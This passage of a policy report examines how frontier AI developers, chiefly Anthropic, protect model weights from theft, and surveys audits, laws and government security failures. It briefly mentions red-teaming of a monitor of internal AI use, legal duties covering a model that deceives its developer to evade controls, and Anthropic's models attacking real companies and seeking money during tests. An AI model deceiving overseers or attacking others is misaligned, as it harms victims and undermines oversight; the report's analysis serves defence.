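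The report also kept the exception for insiders that Stein-Perlman criticised in 2025. Anthropic calls the people covered by the exception "sophisticated insiders", though an engineer can meet the definition without being especially skilled. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so by Anthropic's own account its standard falls short of SL3 on this point. That makes the *Financial Times*'s rating more believable, even if RAND never saw inside the company.

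The August report kept these limits. In it, Anthropic conceded that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Faisal reports that Anthropic said it was investing heavily to be able to do so. Both reports list ten controls. The descriptions below follow the February report, and the last column is a judgement about what each control does not protect against.

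| Control | How it works | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice | A patient thief, or someone who removes a disk |
| Two-person approval | A second employee approves each request for access to the weights | Two accomplices, or a flaw in the approval software |
| Approved software only | Employees' devices refuse to run any other program | A flaw in an approved program |
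| Hardware security keys | Each key works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page is useless | Someone who takes over a session after login |
| Device authorisation | Only devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems holding weights | An approved device under an attacker's control |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Nobody can save weights outside the company's protected area | An insider at the cloud company |
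| Hourly logins for powerful accounts | Stolen access soon expires | An attacker who acts quickly or stays on the device |
| Separated networks | A break-in at a less sensitive system does not open the others | An unknown flaw in the barrier |
| Central monitoring | Software looks for unusual patterns in logs from the whole company | Theft that looks like ordinary work |
| Location checks | Systems reject sensitive commands from outside approved networks | An attacker already inside one |

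Most of these controls are good at making a stolen password useless. But they also depend on the software enforcing them working as designed and on the people with access being honest, and a state may be able to undermine both. Limits on outgoing data depend less on either, because model weights are large and therefore slow to copy out, whoever the thief is. A two-terabyte file takes 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second, but more than two days at ten megabytes a second. These limits protect only the weights, because research secrets are small enough to send in an email.

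Anthropic expects defending itself to get harder. It is adding computing power at several providers, some with weaker security than others, and ai.rud.is reports that the company expects attackers to improve faster than defences as models become more capable. A company that stays at the same level on RAND's scale may therefore be getting easier to steal from.

### How outsiders could check

A developer's own reports are the easiest evidence to obtain, but the developer decides what goes into them. In the public version of its February report, Anthropic marked a redaction at only one of the ten controls, the two-person rule. By August, it had redacted its caveats on six. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had found more weaknesses, become more candid with the people who read the full version, or grown more worried about attackers.

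Anthropic sometimes gives outsiders more access. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own use of AI. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. METR has also examined part of the February risk report, with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. That section was about models automating research, so the finding isn't evidence about how safe the weights are, but it shows that a reviewer with access can reach a less reassuring conclusion than the company did.

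Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose making this kind of scrutiny regular and deeper. They argue that publishing more cannot solve the problem, because many details of a developer's security must stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose that auditors examine those details under secure conditions and publish their conclusions. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Reaching the highest level will require new technology.

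How much access an auditor has affects which faults they can find. Suppose a developer has 5,000 machines and the auditor inspects 300 chosen at random. If 1 per cent of the machines have a serious fault, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If the only fault is a single forgotten server, the chance is 6 per cent. A short audit can therefore establish whether a company is generally careless, but an attacker needs only one way in, and finding it requires either a complete inventory or a team that attacks as an intruder would.

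It also matters who chooses the auditor, as Anderson found with product certificates. Anthropic's trust did not order an outside review of the August report, and thezvi wrote that if he were the trust, he would at least request one next time. The day Anthropic complained about RAND's lack of access, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems to assess models and safety measures. If Anthropic let RAND repeat its assessment with that access, the dispute about SL3 could be settled in a few months.

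### Ways to enforce a standard

Governments already enforce security at private companies in several ways, and each would suit a different part of the problem.

The lightest form of regulation is to make developers publish their own security plans and punish them for breaking or misdescribing those plans. Officials don't have to choose defences for a technology that changes every few months, and companies can adopt better ones without waiting for new rules. But developers can also change their plans when it suits them. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a company's risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would still trust Anthropic and OpenAI to react to an obvious danger their rules missed.

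A government can also require better security from the companies it buys from. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a requirement that contractors hold cybersecurity certificates, after years in which they had mostly assessed themselves. The same approach could work for AI developers because they want government business, and it needs no new regulator. But the Pentagon's scheme protects information that contractors handle for the government, so officials would need to extend it to model weights. A developer could also turn down the contracts to avoid the requirements.

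Licensing gives officials much more control. American nuclear power plants cannot operate without a licence, and under a 2005 law their regulator stages mock attacks on them at least every three years. These test whether the defences work, which reviewing written security policies cannot do. Licensing with mock attacks is probably the best model for making sure that developers actually reach SL3 or SL4. It would need inspectors who understand both computing clusters and state hackers, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. Since 1967 the nuclear rules have also excused plant owners from building defences against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", on the grounds that resisting a hostile state is the government's job.

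The last method is for the government to help protect AI companies by vetting staff, sharing secret intelligence and perhaps guarding the sites where the most valuable models run. No other method gives companies the capabilities that only states have, and SL5 may be unachievable without this help. Government protection would also give officials great influence over developers and could exclude many of the foreign researchers those developers employ.

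Some models already run on government-approved networks. In February, Anthropic listed versions of Claude on Amazon's "Secret" and "Top Secret" clouds, for users with security clearances, and said it was not monitoring their use at the time. Clearances reduce the risk from users, but each deployment adds another copy of a model to protect, in a place where the developer sees less of what happens.

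### What the law requires

By December 2026 developers had some legal duties on security, though none that set a level on RAND's scale.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty on security | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers how the company secures unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
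| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| European Union's AI Act | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Protect the most capable models and the equipment they run on to an "adequate" level | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under a voluntary code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

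The European code of practice is the most specific of these. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights. Cheap, routine controls like this register were missing in many of the breaches at AI developers and elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused to.

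The United States had no comparable federal law when Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June. The company argued that transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI, and that US states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passes a strong law. It also wanted developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. In December, Neuberger said that developers should be "required" to do more, which suggests that the federal government had still not made them do so.

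A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, whereas a fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a company that stands to lose $1 billion spends $61 million on security. If it also expected a $2 billion fine after every theft, it would spend $112 million, and its risk of theft would fall from 7.1 to 4.1 per cent. But if only one theft in ten were detected, the fine would raise its spending only to $67 million. The real incentive is less direct, because these laws punish companies for breaching their duties and not for thefts as such. Large fines do little to prevent thefts that go undetected, so regulators would also have to inspect companies that have reported nothing.

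The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a serious incident can occur without clearly triggering a duty to report. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Whether July's events meet those conditions is debatable. The requirement of death or injury also applies to stolen weights, so a foreign state could copy a frontier model and the developer might not have to tell anyone under SB 53 until the thief had used it to hurt someone.

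Members of Congress have had to ask for information by letter. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real companies during tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent the company questions and then a follow-up complaining that its answers were incomplete. The office asked, among other things, whether Anthropic had told any government body, which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how close a model had come to getting money it had sought. An official investigator would ask similar questions but could require the company to answer them.

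The American government is less able to investigate than it was in 2024. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which wrote the report on Microsoft. The board had wanted CISA to check cloud companies every year, but AsiaOne reports that the agency has lost many of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years.

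### Governments lose secrets too

The most serious objection to relying on governments is their own security record. On the same day as the *Financial Times* story, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The US officials it cited said the hackers used Artex, an AI-powered tool that can attack many organisations in rapid succession. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China denies such accusations in general.

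In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had taken the background-check files of 21.5 million people. Such files would help a foreign state identify Americans with access to secrets who have debts or relatives abroad. If the government began vetting AI researchers, it would create similar files about them.

The personnel office is a better example of rules failing than of a big budget failing, because congressional investigators found that it had been spending only about $7 million a year on cybersecurity. Federal agencies had to certify that their systems were secure, but in late 2014 the inspector general warned that 11 of the office's systems lacked valid certification and advised the director to consider shutting them down. The office kept them running. Like the safety staff at NASA, the inspector general had no power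 to make anyone act on the warning.

The CIA and the NSA had money and expertise, but both had hacking tools stolen. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the NSA. Other attackers soon reused one of them in WannaCry, ransomware that hit hospitals and companies around the world. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's tools, which an employee named Joshua Schulte had taken from an isolated network. The agency's own task force found that staff shared administrator passwords, that the network had no effective controls on removable drives, and that the unit had put building weapons ahead of securing them. It also admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the CIA might never have known.

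These cases strengthen the claim that even rich and expert organisations lose secrets to states and insiders, but weaken the claim that government involvement would prevent it. The CIA unit had a network cut off from the internet, vetted staff and deep knowledge of hacking, which are much of what the third view recommends for AI developers. It lacked measures on the organisational list, such as tight limits on access and someone with the authority to insist on them. A developer that accepted the government's help but kept its own lax habits could lose secrets in the same way.

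Companies can also comply with rules on paper without becoming more secure. A company can write the framework that California requires and have its lawyers approve it, but do nothing about its forgotten servers. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger for audits, which could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology if there are too few good auditors. Mock attacks are harder to pass with paperwork alone, because they test whether attackers can reach the model weights.

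### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Lists of past thefts cannot show whether a company can resist a state, because they leave out the companies that kept the thieves out and those that never noticed them. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, have compiled one such list of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual-property theft between 1995 and 2024.

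Tests would be more informative. With the companies' consent, an agency such as the NSA could send its own hackers against developers that differ in how they control access, suppliers and old machines. If the hackers reached the weights equally often everywhere, the third view, that good management cannot keep a state out, would be right. If they succeeded 90 per cent of the time at badly run companies and 50 per cent at well-run ones, good management would matter even against states. About 20 tests on each kind of company would probably be enough to show that difference, while a comparison of actual breaches would need hundreds of company-years. Repeating the tests after some of the companies had received classified warnings and government vetting would show how much that help added.

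Such tests would still miss part of the threat, because the agency could hardly blackmail a real engineer or spend three years planting a spy. Testing a handful of developers several times each would also give less information than testing 20 separate companies. The agency would have to keep the details secret, though it could publish how often its hackers succeeded.

Intelligence agencies may already have better evidence. An agency that spies on foreign AI laboratories could find stolen weights or training methods there, even if the developer hadn't noticed the theft. If the agency published just the number of such thefts it knew of and how many of the victims were aware of them, the public could make a first estimate of how many thefts are missing from the known breaches.
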